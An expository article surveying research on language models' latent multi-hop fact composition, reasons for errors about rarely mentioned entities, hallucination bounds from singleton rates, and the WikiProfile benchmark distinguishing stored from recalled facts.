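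Once researchers filter out shortcuts, a model's success depends heavily on the kind of bridge entity. The best models of 2024 could combine about 80% of the fact pairs they knew when the bridge was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. One question of the harder kind is "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?"

Testing models on invented facts rules out the possibility that the training text happened to state the combined fact, which filters of this kind can't do. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports on models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, that the researchers fine-tuned on such facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts learned from separate documents, but could when both appeared in the same document. They could also combine an invented fact with a real one from pre-training. That last result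 shows that latent reasoning happens, because no text about the invented fact could have stated the answer. It also suggests that whether a model can combine a fact with another depends on how it learned that fact.

### Two look-ups in one pass

When a model recalls a single fact, its early layers add information about the subject to the subject's vector, and its upper layers extract the answer. To answer a two-hop question, the model must do this twice in one pass, and it can't begin the second look-up until the first has produced the subject of the second.

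For the Lennon question, Biran and colleagues describe three stages:

1. In the early layers, the vector at the end of the first description ("the performer of *Imagine*") comes to encode John Lennon.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last token of the prompt.
3. In the upper-middle layers, the last token's vector comes to encode Lennon's spouse, Yoko Ono.

Researchers read the models' internal vectors with a method called Patchscopes. It copies a vector from the original question into a second prompt that asks the model to describe an entity, and the model's reply shows what the vector encodes. In the questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity, which links the two facts, first appeared at layer 9 of 32 on average, and the final answer at layer 13 or 14. The method is imperfect, and across six models it found the bridge entity at the expected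 position in only 41 to 78% of cases.

Finding a representation of Lennon in a vector doesn't prove that the model uses it to reach the answer. In the best-known causal test, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They broke the model's activity into features, which are patterns that each stand for a recognisable concept, and traced which features drove which. "Dallas" activated features for Texas, while "capital" and "state" activated features that push the model towards naming a capital. Together these led to "Austin".

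The researchers then replaced the Texas features with those of other places, leaving the prompt unchanged. With California's features the model answered "Sacramento", and with Georgia's it answered "Atlanta". The second look-up therefore depends on the bridge entity. But the researchers also found a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed Texas and worked alongside the two-step route. This one prompt, which the model answered correctly, shows that a model can reason in two steps, but not how often it does.

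### When the bridge comes too late

This sequence suggests that the network can fail to combine the facts if it resolves the bridge entity late, because the remaining layers may not store the second fact.

Biran and colleagues compared questions that each model got right with questions that it got wrong despite knowing both facts. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed. But in two of the six models, Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

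They tested the idea more directly with back-patching. They ran a question the model had got wrong, saved a token's vector from a later layer, and ran the question again with that vector inserted at the same token in an earlier layer. The layers in between could then process the partly finished result a second time. This produced the right answer with at least one pair of layers for 32 to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the token.

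This test is generous because one successful pair of a later and an earlier layer is enough, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. Nobody can pick the right pair in advance without knowing the answer, so the method isn't a practical fix. But it shows that the model often had the information it needed and could have produced the answer with more processing.

In the Llama models, back-patching worked more often at the last token of the prompt than at the end of the first description, which suggests that the second look-up is the weaker stage. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou reach a similar conclusion by a different method in *Back Attention*. They divide recall into four stages and trace many multi-hop failures to the last one, in which the network extracts the attribute that the relation specifies.

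*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) adds evidence that an entity is of little use if the model identifies it after the second look-up has started. Shi replaced the vector at the end of a description, such as "the country of citizenship of" a given person, with the vector the model has when it reads the country's name. In Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B, doing this in the early to middle layers raised accuracy on the second question from 3–6% to 20–26%, which is most of what naming the country outright achieved. Doing it in the late layers had no such effect.

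### Questions that skip the bridge

Models do not always go through the bridge entity, even when they answer correctly. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate result by translating each layer's vector into words. When a three-billion-parameter Llama model gave the Spanish for a word's opposite, they could clearly see the English opposite in the intermediate layers. But they found no sign of the director when the model gave the birth year of a film's director.

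The model's route was fairly predictable. The direct route was common on tasks where one fixed shift in vector space leads from the question's subject to the answer ($r^2 = 0.65$ across tasks). Accuracy was only weakly related to whether an intermediate result was visible, so the direct route can work well. The method might also miss an intermediate result, such as a director, whose representation doesn't translate easily into words.

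Liu and colleagues question the step-by-step account for longer chains. In four-fact questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer was readable at the last token by layer 4.2 on average. The first bridge entity became readable later, at layer 5.6, at the subject's position. A model that worked through the facts strictly in order would not reach the final answer before the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers recall many loosely related facts at once, including some from the end of the chain, and that later attention selects among them.

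They found no such inversion in two-hop questions, so the three stages still describe those reasonably well. But their results suggest that an early association with the answer can guide the model's choice, and that this matters more in weaker models and longer chains.

### What small models learn from scratch

As with the reversal curse, researchers have looked for the cause by training small models on invented worlds, where they control every sentence.

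The set-up of Wang and colleagues (2024) has become standard. The training text contains each individual fact, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". It also contains two-hop sentences, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964", but only about a subset of the facts. The model first memorises these sentences. After much longer training, it begins to answer unseen two-hop questions, a delayed improvement known as grokking. The lower layers now find the bridge entity (Michelle, in this example) and the upper layers look up its attribute. But the model still fails to combine facts that were never used in a two-hop training sentence, although it can recall each of them.

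Zhang, Wang and colleagues repeated this with an eight-layer model in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) and examined the two positions in the chain separately.

| First fact appeared in two-hop training sentences | Second fact appeared in two-hop training sentences | Result on new two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Learns to answer them |
| No | Yes | Improves later in training |
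| Yes | No | Stays near chance |
| No | No | Stays near chance |

Whether a model can combine two facts depends only on how it was trained on the second one. When it answers "When was Michelle born?", the lower layers find "1964" and the upper layers only have to turn that representation into an output. In a two-hop question, the model must first work out that the person is Michelle, and it doesn't represent her until the middle layers. The upper layers then have to look up her birth year, which they never learned to do from training on the single fact.

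Zhang and colleagues checked this by testing whether a linear formula could predict the final layer's vector from the vector at layer 5. The predictions were almost perfect for single facts but much worse for two-hop questions, so the upper layers were doing something more complicated than passing on an answer in the two-hop case.

They also tried two repairs. In the first, they trained only the upper layers on the missing facts, with the entity and relation given as internal vectors instead of words. This greatly improved accuracy in the two failing rows of the table. In the second, they made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so that whatever the lower layers learn is also available higher up. This model succeeded consistently in all four rows.

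Training on a single fact stores it in layers that the model has already passed by the time it starts the second step of a two-hop question. The reversal curse has a similar cause, since training on "A is B" changes the entry that the direct question uses but not the one that the reverse question uses.

### Which sentences make a fact usable?

If the problem is where the model stores a fact, the form of the training sentences should matter. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested this in English with 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes, a friend and an enemy. Every person had ordinary biographies, but only some also appeared in combined facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend.

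The researchers added combined facts in nine ways. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about three quarters of the people with combined facts and tested them on everyone else. For the remaining quarter, who had appeared in combined facts but not in the fine-tuning, two-hop accuracy reached 76% at best. For people who had never appeared in combined facts, it stayed at 1 or 2% in all nine conditions.

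Some of the added text also made the models forget basic facts about the second group, with single-fact accuracy falling as low as 37%. But forgetting can't explain the whole failure, because in one condition a Llama-style model correctly answered 99% of the single-fact questions about these people and only 1% of the two-hop questions.

The wording of the combined facts also mattered. When the researchers used only sentences that named the friend, accuracy on two-fact questions stayed at about 2%. Sentences that left the friend unnamed, as the test questions did, raised it to 54% or more. The models had learned something about particular people rather than a general method for chaining facts, since their accuracy on three-fact questions never rose above 2%, even for people about whom they answered two-fact questions well.

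In a symbolic world of 200 entities, a model learned to combine facts it had never seen combined. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) held 5% of the facts out of all two-hop training sentences, and as usual the model could not combine them. They then showed the model every fact a second time with a placeholder in front, so that the fact's relation stood where the second relation of a two-hop question stands. The model went from answering almost none of the held-out questions to answering all of them. This result shows that Karmim and colleagues are too strict, at least in this setting, when they conclude that a model can combine facts about a person only if that person appeared in combined facts during pre-training.

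The trick works only if the facts that appear in two-hop sentences also appear in the new format. Removing them from that format brought the failure back, and removing all the two-hop sentences left the model unable to combine any facts. The placeholder lets the model apply a method it learned on some facts to the others, but it doesn't teach that method on its own.

### Does ordinary training undo the skill?

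Most of these small experiments train the model to predict only the answer in each sentence, whereas real language models are trained to predict every token. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested whether this difference matters. Their test questions used bridge entities that had never served as a bridge in training. A standard eight-layer transformer and two looped designs, which run the same layers twice, answered at most 1.2% of these questions correctly under either kind of training.

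Zhang and Chen built looped models that pass the predicted bridge entity to the second round as an ordinary input token. The best version ended at 96 to 100% accuracy when trained to predict only answers. When it was trained on every token, accuracy peaked at 78% on average and then declined, ending between 14 and 86% in six runs. The models could still recall both facts during the decline, but the second look-up deteriorated.

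One suspected cause was the unpredictable tokens. After "the mother of Anna's", for example, the text might go on to her birthplace, her job or her sister. The model then learns which of these happened to follow in the training set, which has nothing to do with combining facts. Removing this influence raised the average peak to 93% but did not stop the decline, so part of the cause remains unknown.

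It is unclear how far this applies to real models. These networks have only about 3.4 million parameters, and only the specially designed ones learned a skill that further training could erode. Zhang and Chen also trained on just two to four two-hop sentences per fact. Other experiments used many more and had more success with plain looped models.

### A new fact in an old model

Large models show a related failure after fine-tuning on new facts. Shi fine-tuned three models with seven or eight billion parameters on changed facts, such as a person's new Japanese citizenship. Shi then asked questions that also required a second fact, such as who is the head of state of that person's country. The models repeated the changed facts 97 to 100% of the time and already knew 86 to 91% of the second facts, but they answered only about 30% of the questions correctly. Before the fine-tuning, they had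 answered 51 to 54% of the same questions correctly.

The model again failed to pass the result of the first look-up to the second. Shi measured the vector for the phrase "the country she is a citizen of" inside Qwen2.5, near the end of the layers where the second look-up reads it. Before the update, the vector was closer to the new country than to the old one in 23% of questions. Fine-tuning raised this only to 38%, so the model had learned to say "Japan" without reliably learning to represent the person's country as Japan.

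When Shi replaced that vector with the one the model produces when it reads the new country's name, accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions rose from 21–28% to about 54%. Adding a term to the training loss that pulls the phrase's vector towards the new country's vector worked better, giving 71% accuracy in Qwen2.5 without any two-hop training questions.

In these tests, the model had learned the second facts in pre-training, and only the first ones were new. That is the easier case in the table above, which may be why accuracy fell to 30% rather than to zero.

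### When the facts are in the prompt

When both facts are in the prompt, a model does not need to recall them from its weights. *ImplicitHop* tested this with real chains of facts, but used invented names so that the models could not rely on memory. It also mixed in 16 decoy chains. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron answered every two-hop question correctly without writing out any steps, compared with 37 to 64% when they had to recall the facts from memory. These models therefore have more difficulty retrieving facts they can use in a chain than chaining them.

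Models can still fail to combine facts when the prompt supplies them. When the prompt described a random network of 50 to 60 points, the same three models named a point exactly two links away from a given start only 9 to 40% of the time. This task is harder because the model also has to exclude points that are one link away.

Smaller models can fail to combine two facts even when the prompt states both in simple sentences. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models with up to eight billion parameters, most of them on a trillion tokens of web text. The test prompt gave three people's birth years, stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for a birth year. Guessing among the three years would be right 33% of the time. Most models did no better, and the best eight-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%.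 That advantage mostly disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

These were base models with no later training in reasoning, so they are not comparable to finished chatbots. But the result shows that models learn two-step retrieval very slowly from this quantity of web text, even when they don't have to remember anything.

### Why large models do better than small ones

Frontier models can combine facts from memory. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, tested this in a LessWrong post in January 2026 with questions such as "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" Without writing any steps, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered about 60% of the two-hop questions and about a third of the three-hop ones, while the original GPT-4 answered about 10% of the two-hop questions. Gemini's score is close to the top of the range that *ImplicitHop*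 found for open models later that year.

The small models that score 1% were tested in controlled experiments, on facts that the training text never presented in a combined form. On the web, a well-known country appears in many sentences as the place where something happened or someone lives, often followed by more facts about the country. Such text could teach a model to look up a country's attributes from the middle of the network. Sentences that mention a year indirectly and then say what else happened in it are probably rarer, which would explain why years make poor bridges between facts.

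The same idea explains the results of the tests with invented facts. Models fail to combine two invented facts because they have never used the second one as a second step. They can combine an invented fact with a real one that follows it because they learned to use the real one that way in pre-training. No experiment has yet confirmed this for a large model by checking its training text, and Karmim and colleagues list the effect of naturally co-occurring facts as an open question. Size probably helps too, since a model with more layers has more of them left for the second look-up after the first.

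On this view, a model should be best at combining facts about famous entities in common relations. A high average score is therefore little evidence that it can combine two facts that rarely appear near each other.

### How a familiar association produces a wrong answer

When the two-step route fails, the network still outputs something, and the words of the question influence what that is. Suppose someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Chicago. The right answer is Springfield, by way of Illinois. But "Chicago" together with "capital" and "state" may also favour the name of a large, familiar city directly. The network adds up the contributions from all routes before it turns the scores into probabilities. With made-up numbers, a weak two-step route gives this:

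| | Springfield | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the route through Illinois | 2 | 0 |
| Score from direct association | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 2 | 3 |
| Probability | 27% | 73% |

If the two-step route through Illinois contributed 5 instead of 2, the model would give Springfield a probability of 88%. The direct association is equally strong in both cases, but it decides the answer only when the two-step route is too weak to outweigh it. The model may then give the wrong city a high probability.

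Testing the facts one at a time doesn't reveal the problem, because "What is the capital of Illinois?" doesn't contain the word "Chicago" and so doesn't trigger the competing association. In the Dallas example, the direct connection happened to favour the right city, so the two routes supported each other.

Answers that name the bridge entity fit the same pattern. Resolving "Hamlet's country" makes "Denmark" a more likely output, and if the second look-up adds too little, the model answers "Denmark". In Shi's experiments, 25 to 56% of the wrong answers after fine-tuning named the bridge entity, such as "Japan" when the question asked for a head of state. Shi also describes models that name the head of state of the person's former country. That answer would have been right before the update, so a reader who didn't know of the change would have no reason to question it.

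## Why do models make more errors about rarely mentioned people and things?

Models also get direct questions about single facts wrong, most often when the question is about a rare entity, meaning a person, place or thing that the training text seldom mentions. Two papers from late 2022 established this pattern, one by counting documents in the training text and the other by using Wikipedia page views as a substitute for such counts.

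### How often the training text mentions a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues studied models whose training text is public. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest model, BLOOM-176B, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

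The document counts are rough. When the researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions, only a third of the documents contained enough information to answer. People who could read the relevant background text did best on the questions with few matching documents, which suggests that those questions aren't harder in themselves.

A retraining experiment gave stronger evidence that relevant documents in the training data improve a model's accuracy. The researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model, then deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the text, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions that had few, because both did poorly on them.

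Adding more text of the same kind may not solve the problem, because the same facts tend to be rare across training sets. Kandpal and colleagues compared the document counts in five training sets and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

### Do larger models recall more rare facts?

On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of BLOOM models rose linearly with the logarithm of their size, but so slowly that matching human accuracy would take more than $10^{18}$ parameters. Elsewhere, the same paper gives $10^{15}$ as an example of the number needed, which is still thousands of times the size of the largest BLOOM model.

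In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) found that larger models did better mainly on questions about popular subjects. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about entities of widely varying popularity, measured by monthly Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%.

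Later tests of many more models found that size does help with obscure facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters on 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Overall accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of size ($R^2 = 0.91$), as larger models correctly answered questions from more obscure tiers. Newer models were not measurably better than older ones of the same size. The choice of questions favours a steady rise, because Li dropped those that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name both the field and one real piece of work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

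Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored how closely each reference matched a real publication. The average quality followed

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Size and frequency together explained 60% of the variance across 16 models.

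In the middle part of the curve, a Llama model ten times larger scored about 0.22 higher, while scores were about 0.08 higher on topics with ten times as many works. At those rates, a tenfold increase in model size makes up for a several-hundredfold drop in the number of works on a topic. This estimate probably understates the effect of frequency, because each new paper on a topic adds facts to remember as well as repeating old ones.

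Smith and colleagues suggest that facts interfere with one another. A model stores more facts than its vectors have dimensions, so the directions that represent the facts overlap. In a space with $N$ dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. Repetition can make a fact stand out by strengthening its signal, and a larger model can do so by reducing interference. The data fit this account but don't rule out others.

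### What facts that appear once reveal

Making a model larger doesn't help it with a fact that the training text never contained. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a calibrated base model must therefore make errors at a certain rate. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

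Facts that appear once in the training text are worth counting, even though a model could memorise them, because their number indicates how many facts the text left out. Suppose the text contains ten statements of birthdays, including some about two little-known people, Okafor and Lindqvist.

| | Einstein | Curie | Turing | Okafor | Lindqvist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of statements | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

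If we remove one of the ten statements at random, there is a 2 in 10 chance that the other nine don't mention the same person, because only Okafor and Lindqvist appear just once. The removed statement stands in for a new one that the model has never seen, so about 20% of new statements should concern people whose birthdays the model has not come across. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing.

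The general version is just as short. Let $\mu_c$ be the probability that a statement concerns person $c$, and let $N$ be the number of statements in the training text. The singleton rate is the number of people who appear exactly once, divided by $N$. Its expected value is

$$\sum_c \mu_c (1-\mu_c)^{N-1}$$

This is also the probability that a new statement is about someone whom none of the $N-1$ earlier statements were about. The new statement is about person $c$ with probability $\mu_c$, and each earlier one was about someone else with probability $1-\mu_c$.

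The singleton rate is a share of statements, not of people. In the example, two of the five people (40%) appear once, but the singleton rate is 20% because their statements make up 20% of the total.

For a person missing from the text, the model can only guess among 365 dates, so it is wrong 364 times in 365. If it always gives a date, it gets 19.9% of birthdays wrong. It could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but a base model learns to match its training text, in which a date usually comes next. A calibrated model's high-probability answers make up the same share of its output as of the real text. A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated in this sense.

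The full result is that, with at least 99% probability,

$$\text{error rate} \geq sr - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $sr$ is the singleton rate, $|E|$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and $\delta$ is the model's miscalibration. For birthdays, $|E|$ is 364. With a singleton rate of 20%, a billion training statements and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is about 19%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is barely above the singleton rate, so the bound is nearly as high as it can be.

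### When the bound applies

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship using simple models that predict each item in a list from the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 statements about films. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements in the models' output rose from about 0 to about 50%. The models also became less calibrated, which lowers the minimum error rate, so the actual error rate can stay well below the singleton rate.

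They then made models less calibrated on purpose by repeating some training examples. In T5-Small, a small transformer, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements by about 40%. But late repetition increased false statements in two GPT-2 models. Miscalibration allows a model's error rate to fall below the singleton rate, but doesn't ensure that it will.

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that the questions follow the same distribution as the text, and that the facts are arbitrary, so knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help predict Okafor's. Errors in the text would tend to raise the error rate, while a usable pattern in the facts would lower it. On PopQA, models often got the country right even for obscure subjects, probably because names contain clues. If such clues made half of the guesses about unseen people correct, the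 minimum error rate in the example would fall from about 20% to about 10%.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, worked out what happens when some unseen statements are more likely to be true than others. If each plausible candidate has a 50% chance of being true, a model should produce one correct new statement for every false one. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and the models made more correct new proposals when more of the training facts appeared only once. The singleton rate therefore estimates how much the training text leaves out, but the proportion of the model's new statements that are false depends on the patterns available to it.

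The bound doesn't explain every error about a rare entity. Kalai and Vempala point out that even obscure papers usually appear several times online, in lists of publications and on authors' websites, so their argument doesn't explain why models invent references. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, which fits Smith and colleagues' finding that larger models give more accurate references. The bound also doesn't cover facts that a model has stored but can't recall, which *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found to be common for rare entities.

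### Three kinds of rarity

A fact can be rare because its subject is obscure, because its answer is obscure, or because two familiar entities seldom appear together.

| Kind of rarity | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rare subject | Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son? | Tom Cruise |
| Rare answer | Who is Tom Cruise's mother? | Mary Lee Pfeiffer |
| Rare pairing | In which city was Tom Cruise born? | Syracuse |

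Cruise and Syracuse are both well known, but most text about either one doesn't mention the other. The first two questions concern the same fact, so the same documents mention both people. How rarely the two people are mentioned together therefore can't explain why GPT-4 answered one question and not the other.

The effects of a rare subject, a rare answer and a rare pairing of the two are hard to separate, because two entities can't appear together more often than the rarer one appears at all. Kandpal and colleagues found one sign that the pairing matters most. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned only one of them no longer predicted accuracy.

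Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, compared all three directly. They asked models, including ChatGPT and Llama 3 8B, who directed a film, who performed a song, and where a basketball player was born. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page about it, and a pairing's frequency by the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both entities. They then calculated partial correlations, which show how closely one measure tracks accuracy after removing what the other two can predict. The averages across models are:

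| Questions | Pairing | Subject | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film directors (6 models) | 0.26 | 0.25 | −0.03 |
| Song performers (6 models) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Players' birthplaces (3 models) | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The pairing was the best predictor in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and question type. It was clearly the best for songs, but for films the popularity of the subject was almost as good a predictor. All of these correlations are modest, partly because Wikipedia counts only approximate how often each fact appears in the training text.

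Models are also more accurate on a fact that dominates what people write about its subject than on a fact that appears equally often but is just one detail among many. For example, a film's director is often the main thing people mention about it, whereas a player's birthplace is usually a minor detail.

### Familiar wrong answers

On the basketball questions, unusually, the popularity of the right answer predicts accuracy best for two of the three models. This may be because the models often guess. A model that names a large city whenever it can't retrieve the answer will be right more often about players from large cities.

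ChatGPT's errors support this explanation. When it got birthplaces wrong, it often named the same cities. Only 13% of these wrong answers were distinct, compared with about 80% for films and songs. The cities were also well known. The median wrong answer had a page in 186 language editions of Wikipedia, compared with 75 for the median correct answer to the same questions.

Ni and colleagues conclude that models tend to replace the right answer with a more familiar one. The evidence is strong for basketball, where the wrong city was more popular than the right one in 69 to 79% of errors by the five models other than ChatGPT. It is weaker for films (48 to 64%) and songs (44 to 60%), since about half would be expected if right and wrong answers were equally popular. ChatGPT's wrong film directors were less popular than the right ones, with a median of 5 language editions compared with 21.

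Some wrong answers are closely connected to the subject instead. For example, a model may name a film's producer when asked for its director. In the same five models, 33 to 47% of wrong answers about birthplaces appeared alongside the subject more often than the right answer did. For films and songs, the share was no more than 16%.

A model can make such errors without any special bias towards familiar names. Suppose it has stored nothing about certain players, only that 5% of all players come from Chicago and fewer come from any other city. Chicago is then the most probable answer for each of them. If the model always gives its most probable answer, as in this study, it will be right 5% of the time, and every wrong answer will name a more common birthplace than the true one. Mallen and colleagues saw the same behaviour in PopQA, where models often answered "red" when asked for the colour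 of something.

### Does fame mislead models?

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that models made fewer mistakes when the wrong option was the more famous one. If fame alone drew models towards wrong answers, they should have made more. Each of the study's 2,925 Scientist QA questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two people, then adds a fact that rules one out, and the model has to choose between the two names. For example, a description might fit both Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein until it adds that the person did not formulate special relativity.

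The researchers tested four models, each with two settings for how much text it wrote before answering. They scored fame by combining the views, length and external links of a scientist's Wikipedia page. In all eight cases, the models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. GPT-5.2 at its higher setting was wrong 8.2% of the time when the wrong scientist was more famous and 13.5% of the time otherwise. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its lower setting, the rates were 17.4% and 34.2%.

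This result is compatible with the findings on birthplaces because the tasks are different. When a model answers from memory, it can give a well-known city instead of the right one simply because the well-known city is more common. In Scientist QA, the question supplies both names, so a famous name loses most of this advantage.

Fame can also help a model reject the wrong name. To choose Fermi in the example, the model has to recall that Einstein formulated special relativity, which is one of the best-known facts about him. If the wrong name belonged to an obscure scientist, the fact needed to rule them out would probably be obscure too. Kandpal and Mallen and their colleagues found that models are worse at recalling facts about obscure people, which probably explains why fame reduces errors here.

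Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to associations between a scientist and a particular institution, award or field. That fits the results for films and songs, where the frequency of the pairing predicted accuracy and the popularity of the answer hardly did. But neither group could inspect the training text, so neither has shown that frequent pairings cause the wrong answers. In their retraining experiment, Kandpal and colleagues deleted documents that supported the right answer. To test whether pairings cause errors, researchers would still need to delete documents that link a subject to a common wrong answer, retrain the model and check whether it still makes the mistake.

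## When a model answers wrongly, is the fact missing or only out of reach?

A wrong answer looks the same whether the model never stored the fact or stored it and failed to produce it. A missing fact calls for more training text or a larger model, but the model may produce a stored fact if the question or the way of answering changes. Ordinary tests have only one question per fact, so researchers have to test the same fact in several ways to tell the two cases apart.

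### One fact, ten questions

WikiProfile is a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. Researchers at Google and the Technion built it for the paper *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* and tested 13 models on it: four Gemini models, five GPT models and four sizes of Gemma 3, Google's family of open models. The newest were Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, so the results don't cover their replacements.

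Each fact connects two entities from the opening paragraph of an article. For example, according to the article on the Scottish band Love and Money, three former members of the band Friends Again formed it with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Love and Money comes before Paterson in the text, so a direct question asks for Paterson and a reverse question asks for Love and Money.

| Questions | What the model sees | Right answer |
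|---|---|---|
| 1 completion | The article up to the words "along with bassist" | Bobby Paterson |
| 1 question in context | The same passage, then a question asking for the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
| 2 direct | Only a question asking for the bassist, in two wordings | Bobby Paterson |
| 2 reverse | Only a question asking for the band, in two wordings | Love and Money |
| 4 multiple choice | Each direct and reverse question with four options | As above |

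Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions. It also discarded facts that seemed easy to guess and questions for which a Google search turned up more than one answer. Each tested model then answered every question eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers. The grade for a question is

$$g = \frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{correct answers} + \text{incorrect answers}}$$

Answers such as "I don't know", and answers too vague to grade, count as neither correct nor incorrect. They made up less than 5% of responses for most models, because the models were prompted to reply with only the answer. A hedged wrong answer counts as incorrect. WikiProfile therefore measures whether a model can produce a fact, not whether it expresses uncertainty.

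### From grades to a profile

A model has encoded a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on the completion or on the question in context. It knows the fact if its grade is above 0.5 on all four direct and reverse questions. The researchers always test encoding with the model's thinking off, because a model that writes intermediate text might work out an answer it never stored. They test knowledge with thinking both on and off, which gives five profiles.

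| Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Either | Direct recall |
| Yes | No | Yes | Recall with thinking |
| Yes | No | No | Recall failure |
| No | No | Yes | Inference without encoding |
| No | No | No | Encoding failure |

Suppose a model gives these answers about Love and Money without thinking. The numbers are made up.

| Question | Correct | Incorrect | "I don't know" | Grade |
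|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Question in context | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Direct, first wording | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Direct, second wording | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Reverse, first wording | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Reverse, second wording | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

The model just misses the threshold on the completion but passes the question in context, so it has encoded the fact. It fails both reverse questions, so it does not reliably recall the fact without thinking. If thinking raises all four grades above 0.5, the profile is recall with thinking; otherwise it is recall failure. A test with only a direct question would have recorded a success, and a test with only a reverse question would have suggested that the model had never learned the fact.

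### What the models store and what they recall

The table gives results without thinking for six of the 13 models, as percentages of all facts.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Encoded but not recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 25.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 33.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 35.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 40.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 32.5 |
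| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 13.4 |

The strongest models have encoded nearly all the facts in the benchmark, but they fail to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Thinking helps them recall some of the facts they would otherwise miss.

The smallest Gemma model directly recalls 6% of the facts it has encoded and the largest 47%, so recall improves with size. The researchers conclude from these results that a larger model stores more facts but doesn't necessarily get better at recalling them. The last column supports this, rising from 13% to 40% between the smallest model and the largest, but a larger model also has more stored facts that it could fail to recall.

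Rare facts show the same pattern of good storage and poor recall. The researchers compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. For Gemini 3 Pro, the results were:

| | Popular | Rare | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5 points |
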